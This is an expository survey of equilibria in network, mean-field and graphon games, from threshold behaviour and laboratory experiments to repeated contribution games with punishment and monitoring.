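The threshold pattern can also break down if players know how many neighbours each of their neighbours has. Galeotti and colleagues consider a game of complements with this information in which everyone has one or two neighbours. Acting earns −1, 1 or 3 when zero, one or two neighbours act, and not acting earns 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In one equilibrium, the only players who act are those in pairs linked only to each other. Some players with one neighbour then act and nobody with two does, the reverse of the usual order for complements. An equilibrium with the usual order still exists.

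### Sum, maximum, minimum or average

The argument for a threshold relies on the assumption that an extra neighbour who does nothing leaves the payoff unchanged. This holds if payoffs depend on the sum of the neighbours' actions or on their maximum, as in the best-shot game. Feri and Pin show that other payoff rules can change the relation between degree and action.

Suppose vaccination gives complete protection at a cost, and an unvaccinated player stays healthy only if all its neighbours are vaccinated. The payoff then depends on the minimum of the neighbours' actions. The game is still one of substitutes, since a player has less need to get vaccinated when its neighbours are vaccinated. But the more neighbours a player has, the less likely they are all to be vaccinated, so the players with many neighbours are the ones who get vaccinated.

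If payoffs depend on the average of the neighbours' actions, players of every degree expect the same average, but it varies less for those with many neighbours. Degree then matters only if payoffs are not linear in that average. Suppose that acting has a fixed payoff and the payoff from not acting rises with the average, but ever more slowly. Not acting is then less risky for players with many neighbours, so they act less. If the payoff from not acting rises ever faster, they act more, and if it rises at a constant rate, degree has no effect.

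A survey of degrees and actions is therefore not enough to tell substitutes from complements. In Feri and Pin's example, half the population has one contact, a third has two and a sixth has three. Vaccination costs 2/3, each contact is an independent draw from the population, and a survey finds that only people with two or three contacts get vaccinated. Two explanations fit:

- In the first, the payoff depends on the minimum, as above. Half the population is vaccinated, so an unvaccinated person with one contact stays healthy with probability 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 left after paying for vaccination. With two contacts the probability is only 1/4, and vaccination is better.
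- In the second, people want to do what others do, and vaccination is worth 1 if at least one contact is vaccinated. With one contact this has probability 1/2, which is less than the cost. With two it has probability 3/4, which is more.

Suppose the authorities vaccinate a further fifth of the population, chosen from people with one contact. Under the second explanation, vaccination becomes worthwhile for everyone and coverage can become complete. Under the first, people with two contacts now have a 0.49 probability of staying healthy without vaccination, and people with three have a 0.34 probability. Both exceed 1/3, so everyone who used to get vaccinated has a reason to stop.

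### Comparison with repeated play

In the best-shot simulations of Cimini and colleagues, contribution falls gradually with degree instead of dropping in the predicted step. The simulated densities on Poisson networks were compatible with the threshold only when the average degree was small. The formula for players who settle in random order gives the same result. At an average degree of 4 and a cost of 1/2, it gives a density of 0.402, which is within the threshold's range of 0.238 to 0.433. At an average degree of 10, it gives 0.240, which is above the range of 0.130 to 0.220.

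Cimini and colleagues also tested whether play could settle at the predicted profile. They fixed players below the threshold degree at contributing and players above it at not contributing, and let only the players at the threshold choose best responses. No run reached a Nash equilibrium. The threshold players soon had nothing to gain by switching, but some of the fixed players would have gained by it.

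On a large Poisson network this is bound to happen. With 10,000 players, an average degree of 4 and a threshold of 3, about 170 links join two players who each have at most two neighbours. Both contribute, and either would rather stop. The test therefore shows that the predicted profile is not an equilibrium for players who can see their neighbours. Play starting from that profile would still settle within two rounds if all players were free to move and did so one at a time, as it does from any starting profile. But contribution would no longer drop from everyone to no one at a single degree.

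In the coordination game, simulation and theory agree better, but only for some payoffs. Cimini and colleagues found that at the critical value of α on Poisson networks, the simulated density lay within the range the threshold allows, and the relation between degree and action approached a step function as the network grew. The agreement was poorer at other values of α and on scale-free networks.

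Dall'Asta compared the Bayes–Nash equilibria of his coordination game with the outcomes players reached by best response when half of them adopted at first. For some thresholds he found two Bayes–Nash equilibria, which seemed unrelated to the densities of adopters that best response produced, particularly when players differed in degree and threshold.

However, the equation he solved is wrong for players who know only their own degree and threshold. Such a player adopts if the expected share of adopting neighbours is at least its threshold, as Dall'Asta himself derives. If F(ρ) is again the share of players whose threshold is at most ρ, the equilibrium density must satisfy ρ = F(ρ), whatever the degrees. In his equation, players instead respond to the actual number of adopting neighbours, which they cannot know. When everyone has the same degree, his equation is identical to the naive mean-field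 equation.

His conclusion still holds when all players have the same threshold θ. With the correct equation, the only equilibrium densities are 0, 1 and θ, and at θ every player is indifferent. Best responses, however, can end at many partial densities.

Cimini and colleagues respond to the mismatch by arguing that the two approaches are intrinsically different and need not give the same results. Dall'Asta likewise warns against treating the two versions of the game as interchangeable. Which version applies depends on what players can see and whether they can still change their action. In the best-shot example with average degree 4 and cost 1/2, 19 per cent of players find that neither they nor any neighbour contributed, and another 15 per cent contributed but have a neighbour who also did. About a third of players would therefore switch if they could see their neighbours' actions and still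 change their own. The average payoff is 0.61, compared with 0.80 for players who settle on a fixed network.

### Five players in a laboratory

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) tested the theory on people in *Experimental Games on Networks*. Their 2013 working paper describes sessions with 580 participants, mostly in groups of five. The game of substitutes was the best-shot game, in which participants earned 100 for access to the good and paid 50 to be active. In the game of complements, an inactive participant earned 50 and an active one earned 33.33 for each active neighbour, so being active paid more only with at least two active neighbours.

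The first experiment used three networks of five players. In Orange, the one with the most links, three players form a triangle and two of them each have one neighbour outside it. Each of the other two networks, a line and a branching tree, can be made from Orange by removing a different link from the triangle.

Some participants knew the network and their position in it. Others knew only their own degree and the probability p of being in the Orange network, which was 0.2 or 0.8. The other two networks were equally likely. Participants played 40 rounds, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups and positions before each one so that nobody could settle into a pattern with particular neighbours. Each treatment had 40 participants in four separate pools.

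In the game of substitutes, whether a player with two neighbours should be active depends on the probability p. In every equilibrium, players with one neighbour are active and players with three are not. At p = 0.8, a player with two neighbours has a 2/3 chance of being in Orange, where both of the player's neighbours have three neighbours and stay inactive, so the player should be active. At p = 0.2, if others with two neighbours stay inactive, the chance of having no active neighbour is only 1/3, so the player should stay inactive too.

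Charness and colleagues found threshold behaviour of this kind. When participants knew only their degree and the equilibrium was unique, an overwhelming majority of choices matched it. When participants knew the network, behaviour in every pool was highly consistent with the same equilibrium. At most positions, the share of active participants was within 10 percentage points of the predicted 0 or 100 per cent.

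In the game of substitutes with a known network, two active players are enough to serve the whole group, but participants chose an equilibrium with three. In Orange, the three are the two outer players and the member of the triangle who has no outer neighbour. The group then earns 350 in total, compared with 400 when two players are active. The equilibrium with three is safer because if any one of them fails to act, only that player loses access to the good. With two active players, one is a member of the triangle who is the only provider for two others, so if that player fails to act, all three get nothing. Boncinelli and Pin's selection result likewise favours the equilibria with the most contributors when the only mistakes are contributors stopping.

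In the game of complements, the Orange network has one equilibrium in which nobody is active and another in which the three players in the triangle are active. Participants who knew they were in Orange played the second, which pays more. Those who knew only that Orange had a probability of 0.8 ended up with nobody active, although there was also an equilibrium in which everyone with two or three neighbours was active.

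Charness and colleagues then raised the probability to 0.95, and activity still declined towards zero. The expected payoffs do not explain this well. If others with two or three neighbours are active, a player with two neighbours expects 66.7 from being active when the network is certain to be Orange, 64.3 at p = 0.95 and 58.3 at p = 0.8, compared with a sure 50 from staying out. A little doubt about the network therefore changed which equilibrium people reached, even though it hardly changed their expected payoffs. Charness and colleagues likewise conclude in their abstract that uncertainty about the network makes it considerably harder to coordinate on a demanding but efficient equilibrium.

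Two further experiments focused on complements. In one, the researchers added a link to each of the three networks, so that every network had an equilibrium in which some players were active. At p = 0.8, participants with two neighbours were active about 80 per cent of the time.

In the other experiment, groups of 20 played on one of three larger networks. Players knew the network and how many neighbours they had, but not their position in it. Each network had two equilibria, one in which nobody was active and one in which everyone with more than one neighbour was. The second and third networks had seven more links than the first, and the third also contained triangles. Across the experiments, Charness and colleagues report strong evidence that more links made the active equilibrium more likely, and weaker evidence that triangles did.

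## Large populations in which each player responds to the average

In the games so far, the average has replaced the actions of a player's particular neighbours. In other games, payoffs depend directly on the average action of the whole population. For example, the price a firm can charge may depend on the average output of its industry. An average-player calculation for these games leaves out no information about links, but it can still have several solutions.

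### A noisy choice between two actions

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, analyse players who choose between two actions, labelled +1 and −1, so the average choice m lies between −1 and 1. Choosing +1 earns a player h + Jm, and choosing −1 earns −(h + Jm). Here h is a leaning towards one action that all players share, whatever others choose, and J is the strength of the average's influence. If J is positive, players gain by siding with the majority. Each player also has a random personal taste for one of the actions. The sharpness of choice, β, is high when these tastes matter little.

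The equilibrium condition follows in three steps.

1. Suppose everyone expects the average to be m. A player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), as under the logit rule.
2. The player's expected choice is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which is tanh(β(h + Jm)). The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.
3. In a large population the actual average is almost exactly the expected choice, so the expectation is correct only if m = tanh(β(h + Jm)).

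With h = 0 and βJ = 1.5, the solutions are 0 and about ±0.86. About 93 per cent of players choose +1 at the positive solution, and about 7 per cent do at the negative one.

The number of solutions depends on whether βJ, the slope of the right-hand side at m = 0, is above 1. The curve flattens as m grows from 0, so if its initial slope is 1 or less, it stays below the line y = m and meets it only at 0. If the initial slope is greater than 1, the curve rises above the line and must cross it again, because the curve never exceeds 1.

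As in the coordination game, a solution is stable only if the slope there is below 1. The slope is 1.5 at 0 and 0.39 at ±0.86, so only the two outer solutions are stable.

A private leaning towards one choice removes the multiplicity only if it is strong enough. With βh = 0.1, 55 per cent of players would choose +1 if they ignored one another. With βJ = 1.5, the stable outcomes are 95 per cent and 10 per cent, with an unstable one at 40 per cent. Everyone expects a higher payoff at 95 per cent, but no player can bring that outcome about alone. At this βJ, the lower outcome disappears only when βh exceeds about 0.21. Brock and Durlauf suggest that interactions of this kind can explain large differences in behaviour between groups.

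A player's own taste and the average together determine its choice. With h = 0, 7 per cent of players prefer +1 so strongly that they choose it in both stable outcomes, another 7 per cent choose −1 in both, and the remaining 86 per cent go with the majority. An observer who knows the average but not the tastes can predict that each player chooses +1 with probability 0.93 in one stable outcome and 0.07 in the other. Watching other players doesn't improve this prediction, because tastes are independent and there are no neighbours to respond to.

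If J is negative, players prefer to differ from the majority, and the equation has exactly one solution, as in the best-shot game.

### Planning against a path

A mean-field game extends this idea to players who act over time. Two groups of mathematicians, Lasry and Lions and Huang, Malhamé and Caines, introduced such games independently in 2006 and 2007. Each player has a state, such as a position or a firm's capacity, and can change it at a cost. An equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

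- each player's plan is the best one against the path that it expects the population to follow;
- the population follows that path if everyone carries out these plans.

Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, call the second condition a consistency check.

For example, suppose all players start at position 0 and have one unit of time to move left or right. Each player minimizes the integral of v²/2 over that time, where v is its speed, plus half the squared distance between its final position and a target, 2·tanh(2m), where m is the average final position. The target lies on the same side of 0 as m. A player does best to move at a constant speed and cover half the distance to the target, so a player who expects m ends at tanh(2m). The equilibrium condition is m = tanh(2m), which is the Brock–Durlauf equation with h = 0 and βJ = 2. Its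 solutions are 0, where nobody moves because nobody expects the others to, and about ±0.96.

Cecchin and Dianetti (2026) note in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* that a short time horizon can leave only one equilibrium. In the example, when players have less than a third of a unit of time, they cover so little of the distance to the target that the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay put.

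### Why a dislike of crowds gives one equilibrium

The usual condition for uniqueness comes from Lasry and Lions. It is easiest to follow in a game where each player chooses a place once, and the payoff is a private value for the place plus a term that depends on how the population is distributed. Suppose there were two equilibrium distributions, A and B.

1. When the population is distributed as in A, players earn at least as much from A's choices as they would from B's.
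2. When the population is distributed as in B, they earn at least as much from B's choices as from A's.
3. Adding the two inequalities cancels the private values. What remains is a sum over all places of (crowd term in A − crowd term in B) × (share in A − share in B), which must be zero or more.
4. If players dislike crowds, a place that is more crowded in A has a lower crowd term in A. Every difference in shares then makes the sum negative, so A and B must be the same distribution.

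*Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind for players who move continuously and are subject to random shocks. It shows that the sum equals minus the total of two nonnegative quantities. Both quantities must therefore be zero, and there is at most one stationary equilibrium, in which the distribution no longer changes.

*Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for algorithms that solve mean-field games, includes one game that meets the condition and one that does not. In the first, players on a beach with positions 0 to 6 want to be near a bar at position 3 but dislike crowds. In the second, the bars are at positions 2 and 4, and players like crowds. Magnino and colleagues state that if the attraction of the crowd is much stronger than the penalty for being far from a bar, the second game has exactly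 two equilibria, with everyone at one bar or the other.

There are more equilibria. If players move without random errors, everyone gathering at any one of the seven positions is an equilibrium. For example, when everyone is at position 0, a player who leaves loses the whole benefit of the crowd, which is larger than the penalty for being two steps from a bar.

### Firms that gain from one another's output

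Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models of firm competition with strategic complementarities*, study firms whose goods complement one another, so each firm can charge more when the others produce more. An earlier version, Dianetti and colleagues' *Multiple Equilibria in Mean-Field Game Models for Large Oligopolies with Strategic Complementarities* (2024), contains a numerical example in which a firm with capacity x sells at the price

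(1.2m)^ξ / √x.

Here m is the geometric mean of the firms' capacities and ξ is the strength of the interaction. At ξ = 3.8, a 10 per cent rise in m raises every firm's price by 44 per cent. All firms start with a capacity of 1 and can invest to expand it, at a cost that grows with the square of the investment. Random shocks hit each firm separately.

When a firm expects a higher path of average capacity, it invests more. Dianetti and colleagues prove that such a game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium path, with any others in between. To find these two, they start with a guess at the path, compute each firm's best investment and the resulting average capacity, and use that average as the next guess. The guesses rise to the lowest equilibrium if the first is the lowest possible path, and fall to the highest equilibrium if it is the highest possible path. Firms earn at least as much in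 the highest equilibrium as in the lowest.

In the example, the two equilibria differ. Dianetti and colleagues call a high first guess a "coordination device" because it leads firms to invest enough to justify it. Repeated guessing moves away from unstable solutions, such as 0 in the Brock–Durlauf equation, so it could miss an equilibrium between these two.

The example has two equilibria only for an intermediate range of ξ. Below this range, each firm's best plan hardly depends on the others. Above it, Dianetti and colleagues explain uniqueness by the steepness of the best response. Judging by the numbers, there may also be a simpler reason. Even if nobody invests, average capacity m stays above 0.85, so 1.2m stays above 1, and raising it to a high enough power makes investment profitable whatever the other firms do. In a variant where capacity wears out steadily, average capacity would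 fall to about 0.03 without investment. The lowest equilibrium is then close to zero, and there are two equilibria over a much wider range of ξ. In the Brock–Durlauf equation, by contrast, a stronger pull of the average never restores uniqueness.

Players can also reach the lowest and highest equilibria by learning. Adlakha and Johari study games with complementarities, such as investment in computer security, where protecting one's own machine is worth more if others protect theirs. In each period, players observe the current distribution of states, assume that it will last, and follow the plan that is best against it. Among the equilibria in which players with higher states take higher actions, play converges to the lowest if everyone starts in the lowest possible state and to the highest if everyone starts in the highest. As in the threshold games on random networks, the equilibrium reached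 depends on where play starts.

### When the finite game has fewer equilibria

A mean-field game has infinitely many players, so its equilibria need not match those of a large finite game. In their summary of general results, Cecchin and Dianetti report that every mean-field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, with an error that shrinks to zero as the population grows. But they also report that some mean-field equilibria are not the limit of any sequence of exact finite-game equilibria, and that it is still largely unknown which ones are.

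Cecchin and Dianetti answer this question for a class of games much like the movement example, with quadratic costs and a target that depends on the average. Each player is subject to separate small random shocks, and players' plans can depend on all the shocks so far. They prove that the finite game has exactly one equilibrium when there are enough players, even if the mean-field game has several. As the population grows, the average path approaches a path that minimises a potential, a function whose stationary points are the mean-field equilibria.

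In the movement example, this potential is m² − ln cosh(2m). It is 0 at m = 0 and about −0.33 at m = ±0.96, so the equilibrium in which nobody moves is ruled out. Because the game is symmetric, a large population ends near 0.96 or −0.96 with probability 1/2 each, depending on the random shocks. At the start, a player's expected final position is therefore 0, although hardly anyone is likely to end there if the shocks are small.

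For almost every starting average, the potential has only one minimiser, and the limit is then a single path.

### When the finite game has more

Finite games can also have equilibria that the mean-field game lacks. Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium*, constructs such a game with as few as ten players. The players all start at 0 and can move for one unit of time, at the same cost as before. Each player also has a final cost, equal to its final position multiplied by a rate. The rate is the average of the cubes of the other players' final positions. A player who expects a rate r minimizes its total cost by moving a distance r to the left.

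In the mean-field game everyone faces the same rate, so r = −r³, and the only solution is r = 0, where nobody moves. The ten players also have equilibria with five of them at 3 and five at −3. For a player at −3, the cubes of the other nine positions add up to 5 × 27 − 4 × 27 = 27, so the rate is 3 and moving 3 to the left is best. For a player at 3, the rate is −3. There are 252 ways to choose who goes left, so together with the equilibrium in which nobody moves, at least 253 equilibria share the average position 0. In a larger population of N players, the two groups end at plus and minus √(N − 1), so they move further apart as N grows and do not approach the mean-field equilibrium.

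In another of Graber's examples, the rate is 1 if the others' average final position is below 0, and 0 otherwise. Players who expect a rate of 1 move one unit to the left, and those who expect 0 stay where they are. If 50 players start at 2 and 51 start at −1, the game has at least three equilibria.

| Who moves | Final positions | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 players at 2, 51 at −1 | 0.49 |
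| Everyone | 50 players at 1, 51 at −2 | −0.51 |
| Only players who start at 2 | 50 players at 1, 51 at −1 | −0.01 |

In the last of these equilibria, a player at 1 sees the others' positions add up to −2 and expects a rate of 1, while a player at −1 sees them add up to 0 and expects a rate of 0. Both are right because each player leaves itself out of the average and the rate jumps at exactly 0. As the population grows, the averages they see become almost identical, but they still expect different rates. In the mean-field game everyone expects the same rate, so only the first two equilibria have a counterpart there.

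Both examples depend on extreme payoffs, with a rate that can grow without limit or that jumps. Graber shows that if the rate is bounded and changes continuously with the players' positions, the equilibria of large finite games approach mean-field equilibria. He proposes discarding the exceptions, arguing that players in the same game should not form "factions" with different expectations.

### A trembling hand

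That still leaves two equilibria in the example with the jump. To choose between them, Graber adapts the game theorist Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand", the idea that an equilibrium should survive small mistakes. In his version:

1. Each player follows its best plan, but small random movements disturb it.
2. Everyone keeps updating a shared forecast of the final rate as the disturbances happen.
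3. With these disturbances, there is only one consistent forecast for each set of starting positions.
4. As the disturbances shrink, the forecast approaches a limit, which is the selected rate.

The limit solves the kind of equation that describes shock waves, and it can jump from one equilibrium to the other as the starting positions change. In the example, it selects the rate 1 if the starting average is below 1/2 and the rate 0 if it is above. The 101 players start at an average of 0.485, so it selects the equilibrium in which everyone moves. Minimising a potential, as in Cecchin and Dianetti's result, would also put the boundary at 1/2.

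Graber stresses that other kinds of disturbance can select other equilibria, and that the selected rate is sometimes not an equilibrium. His error bound applies to the sum of the errors over all starting positions, so it does not guarantee a good approximation at any particular one.

### Graphon games

A graphon game keeps the infinite population but lets players respond to different averages. *Graphon Games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2023) introduced these games to approximate large networks. Each player has a label between 0 and 1, and a function W(x, y), the graphon, gives the density of links between players labelled x and y. Player x's payoff depends on its own action and on a local average that weights each player y's action by W(x, y). We can also generate finite networks from W by drawing players' labels at random and linking each pair with probability W(x, y).

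For example, suppose the Brock–Durlauf players form two communities of equal size. W is 0.75 for two players in the same community and 0.05 for players in different ones. With h = 0 and βJ = 4, the average choices m₁ and m₂ in the two communities must satisfy

m₁ = tanh(1.5m₁ + 0.1m₂) and m₂ = tanh(1.5m₂ + 0.1m₁).

This system has four stable solutions. In two of them the communities agree, with both averaging 0.89 or both averaging −0.89. In the other two they disagree, with one community averaging 0.81 and the other −0.81. The average over the whole population is then 0, which would be unstable if everyone responded to a single average. Someone who knows only that the overall average is 0 can predict just a 50 per cent chance that any given player chooses +1, but also knowing which community leans which way changes the prediction to 91 per cent for players in one community and 9 per cent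 for those in the other.

Parise and Ozdaglar show, mainly for games with a unique equilibrium, that the equilibrium of a graphon game approximates the equilibria of games on large networks sampled from the graphon. In *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria*, Rokade and Parise drop this restriction and prove two results that hold with probability 1. If equilibria on ever larger sampled networks converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the graphon game. Conversely, every equilibrium of the graphon game is the limit of approximate equilibria on sampled networks.

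The converse guarantees only approximate equilibria, so a large network may have no exact equilibrium near a given graphon equilibrium. In the movement example, the equilibrium in which nobody moves is an approximate equilibrium of every large finite game, but no exact equilibrium stays near it.

Otsuka (2025), in *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games*, extends both results from sampled networks to any sequence of networks that converges to the graphon, but leaves open whether exact equilibria could replace approximate ones. He uses a strict definition of convergence, in which the weight of each link must approach the value of W. Sampled networks, where a link is either present or absent, do not meet this requirement if W lies strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for the two communities.

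Rokade and Parise also show how to compute the equilibria of two classes of graphon games. In one, the population consists of a few groups with fixed link densities, like the two communities, and players have finitely many actions. In the other, best responses are polynomials and the graphon has low rank, which means that a few numbers determine every player's local average. Finding the equilibria then requires solving a few polynomial equations.

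Other graphon games have infinitely many equilibria. In an example by Otsuka, a player whose local average is e is indifferent between all actions from λe to λe + 1, where λ measures the influence of the others. If everyone is linked to everyone and λ = 1/2, the average action can be anything from 0 to 2. At an average of 1, all players may choose 1, or half may choose 0.5 and the other half 1.5. As with the four linked players who share the cost of a public good, the average does not determine each player's action, but here the average can also vary continuously.

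Graphons describe dense networks, in which the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population. If each player still has only four neighbours as the population grows, the share of pairs that are linked tends to zero. The graphon is then zero everywhere, so players in the limit game do not interact.

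## Repeated contribution games with forward-looking players

Players in a mean-field game plan ahead, but each is too small for the others to react to what it does. When the same neighbours meet round after round, a player can base its contribution on what its neighbours did earlier. Neighbours who know this have a reason to contribute that they would not have in a single round.

Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin (2011), in *Collaboration in Social Networks*, study a game where a player who contributes loses X and gives 1 to each neighbour. The contributor gets nothing from its own contribution, unlike the buyer of a book in the best-shot game. In a single round, each player is better off by X if it doesn't contribute, whatever its neighbours do. In the only equilibrium nobody contributes, so the density is 0 and we can infer every player's action from it.

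### Two players and the folk theorem

Suppose two linked players meet in every round and each follows a trigger strategy, contributing until the other fails to and never contributing after that. Let δ now be the discount factor, the value this round of one unit of payoff in the next round.

1. A player who always contributes earns 1 − X in every round, which is worth (1 − X)/(1 − δ) in total.
2. A player who stops earns 1 in the first round, because the other still contributes, and 0 from then on.
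3. Contributing is therefore at least as good as stopping if (1 − X)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ X.

If X is 0.6, the two players can keep contributing as long as a payoff in the next round is worth at least 60 per cent of the same payoff now (δ ≥ 0.6). Never contributing remains an equilibrium at any δ, since neither player gains by contributing alone.

The folk theorem generalises this example. In the version that *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) uses, any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the single round can also occur in an equilibrium of the repeated game if players are patient enough. The basic theorem also assumes that everyone sees what everyone did.

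Suppose X is 0.6 and the players are very patient. If player 1 contributes in a share p₁ of rounds and player 2 in a share p₂, player 1 earns p₂ − 0.6p₁ on average and player 2 earns p₁ − 0.6p₂. Any shares that make both payoffs positive can occur in equilibrium, so the average contribution can be anything from 0 to 1. An average of 0.8 could mean that both players contribute in 80 per cent of rounds, or that one contributes in 90 per cent and the other in 70 per cent.

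### Which threats players would carry out

With more players, it matters who punishes whom. In a triangle with X below 1, suppose players 1 and 2 threaten to stop contributing for good if player 3 stops. Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin argue that player 3 should not believe them, because they would earn nothing by carrying out the threat and 1 − X each by continuing to contribute. Player 3 can therefore stop and collect 2 in every round. If X is between 1 and 2, the threat is believable, because players 1 and 2 would each lose X − 1 per round by continuing to contribute after player 3 has stopped.

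This test of credibility is stricter than the usual one, which a threat passes if no player would gain by abandoning it alone. A threat to stop contributing for good passes the usual test, because nobody wants to contribute when nobody else will. The stricter test also excludes threats that the punishers would gain by dropping together. So when X is below 1, patient players can sustain contributions by all three members of the triangle under the folk theorem, but not in what Dall'Asta and colleagues call a collaborative equilibrium.

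To find these equilibria on any network, let γ be the number of neighbours who would stop if a given contributor did.

- The contributor must lose at least as much by stopping as it saves, so γ ≥ X.
- It must also be willing to punish. If one of the γ neighbours stops, the contributor has only γ − 1 contributions left to protect, and it prefers to stop too only if γ − 1 < X.

So γ is X rounded up to a whole number. Punishment must also be mutual, because a contributor has reason to continue as long as its own γ punishers do, and so would not punish anyone else. A collaborative equilibrium is therefore a part of the network in which each member is linked by mutual threat to exactly γ other members. Members always contribute, and everyone else never does. By the same calculation as for two players, this requires δ ≥ X/γ.

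The argument assumes that players consider only their neighbours' direct reactions and ignore chains of reactions that might come back to them through a loop in the network.

### The ring of six

If X is below 1, γ is 1 and the contributors form separate pairs of neighbours.

| Pairs of contributors | Density | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

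Each contribution costs the contributor X and gives each of two neighbours 1, so the group earns 2 − X per contributor. The density therefore determines the group's total payoff, but not how it is divided among the players. If players 1, 2, 4 and 5 contribute, players 3 and 6 earn 2 each and the contributors earn 1 − X each.

In both equilibria with density 1, everybody contributes in every round, but player 1 exchanges threats with player 2 in one and with player 6 in the other. An equilibrium also includes what players would do in situations that never arise, so an observer who had seen every action so far could not tell which neighbour would stop if player 1 did.

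If X is between 1 and 2, every contributor needs two punishers, so either everybody contributes or nobody does. If X is above 2, no player has enough neighbours to make contributing worthwhile.

The cost also determines how far a deviation spreads. Suppose everybody contributes and player 1 stops. If X is below 1, player 1's partner also stops and the other four continue. If X is between 1 and 2, players 2 and 6 stop in the next round, players 3 and 5 in the round after that, and then player 4.

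### Counting equilibria on large networks

Dall'Asta and colleagues use the cavity method, explained in the section on the best-shot game, to count collaborative equilibria on large random networks. Their equations give the following estimates when everyone has four neighbours.

| Cost X | Threats each contributor needs | Most common density | Equilibria for 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 (pairs) | 0.63 | about 5 × 10²⁸ |
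| Between 1 and 2 | 2 (loops) | 0.80 | about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Between 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.94 | about 6 × 10¹³ |

The most common density rises with the cost because a player who is more tempted to stop will keep contributing only if more of its neighbours contribute. This describes most equilibria and does not mean that a higher cost makes people contribute more. The number of equilibria falls steeply as the cost rises, and never contributing is an equilibrium at every cost. Dall'Asta and colleagues note that players may find it very difficult to coordinate on an equilibrium when costs are high.

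Equilibria with different threats count as different even if the same players contribute. With 100 players and X below 1, about 2 × 10¹¹ equilibria have density 1, and they all have the same action profile.

Observing a neighbour helps less in predicting a player's action here than in the best-shot or coordination games. At X below 1 and the most common density, a player contributes with probability 0.67 if a given neighbour contributes and 0.57 if that neighbour does not. The difference is small because only one of a contributor's four neighbours has to contribute, and an observer cannot see which one.

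If X is below 2, equilibria exist at every density, because adding or removing a pair or a loop of contributors changes the density only slightly. If X is between 2 and 3, each contributor needs three contributing neighbours. As with the holdouts in the coordination game, a large random network has almost no small groups that meet this requirement, so contributions need a critical mass of contributors.

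Dall'Asta and colleagues put the critical mass at a density of about 0.8, but the true figure may be lower. The average number of suitable groups across all random networks of this kind grows exponentially with the population at any density from about 0.39 up to 1. Below about 0.39, a large network almost certainly has no such group.

The number of players who stop after a single deviation changes at the same cost. When X is below 1, a player who stops causes one partner to stop. When X is between 1 and 2, the rest of the player's loop stops too, and the typical length of a loop grows only with the logarithm of the population. When X is above 2, each of the player's three punishers is left with two supporters, too few to cover the cost, so they stop too, and the collapse is likely to spread through the whole group of contributors. High costs therefore come with high densities of contributors,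 which a single player can destroy by stopping.

On networks with hubs, when the cost is a small share of a player's number of neighbours, players with more neighbours are more likely to contribute, the opposite of what happens in the best-shot game. When the cost is a larger share, partial equilibria can disappear. On Poisson networks with average degree 4, this happens at a share of about 0.79.

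### When players see only their neighbours

A player who has to treat all its neighbours alike cannot permanently punish one without punishing the rest. Nava (2015) points out in *Repeated Games and Networks* that a well-connected player may therefore prefer to overlook one neighbour's defection to preserve cooperation with the others. Players may also not know the network beyond their own neighbours, in which case they cannot tell where a defection started or when it will reach them.

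Nava and Piccione (2014), in *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring*, prove that cooperation can be sustained when players know only their own neighbours and think the rest of the network could take any form. If players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which everyone takes the efficient action in every round, and the strategies do not depend on players' beliefs about the rest of the network.

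An earlier version, Nava and Piccione's *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring* (2011), gives a simple strategy for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. Each player counts the defections it owes each neighbour. An unprovoked defection by a neighbour adds one to the count, and the player defects as long as it owes any neighbour a defection. If a player fails to retaliate when it should, both players' counts rise, which discourages players from letting a defection pass.

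In the ring of six with X below 2, suppose player 1 fails to contribute once. Players 2 and 6 withhold in the second round, players 3 and 5 in the third, and player 4 in the fourth. By then everybody has withheld exactly once and nobody owes anything, so all six contribute from the fifth round onwards. Under trigger strategies with X between 1 and 2, the same spread of withholding would have ended contributions for good.

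When players have limited patience, the contributions they can sustain depend on how quickly news of a defection travels. *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky 2012) lets players choose any level of contribution and treats who benefits from a contribution separately from who observes it. In this model, trigger strategies sustain the highest contributions that any strategies can sustain regardless of what players know about who has observed whom. Wolitzky (2014), a correction to the proof, adds an assumption for cases where some players get no benefit from some others. When players are unsure who has observed whom, more complicated strategies can do slightly better, raising one player's contribution from 0.25 to 0.2505 in a three-player example.

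Suppose there are six players, and a contribution of x costs the contributor x and is worth √x to each of the other five. A player who stops contributing saves x per round, but loses √x per round from each player who has learned of it and stopped too. At the highest sustainable contribution, the total saving equals the total loss, with each round weighted δ times as much as the one before. If δ is 1/2, this contribution depends on who can see whom.

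| Who sees whom | Players who stop, weighted by round | Highest contribution each |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 1 | 1 |
| A ring | 1.625 | 2.64 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 2.5 | 6.25 |

In the triangles, news of a defection reaches at most two other players, while in the ring it reaches all five others within three rounds. Every player has two neighbours in both networks, so neither the average degree nor a player's own degree can predict this difference.

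Wolitzky proves that adding links to a fixed monitoring network raises every player's highest sustainable contribution, and that more central players contribute more. Links that carry benefits instead of information can reduce contributions, as in Bramoullé and Kranton's model, where players free-ride on their neighbours' efforts.

### When players see only a noisy total

In a large market, a firm may see only the price, which reflects total output and chance. *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (Green, 1982) shows that firms in such a market are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless they have extraordinarily precise information.

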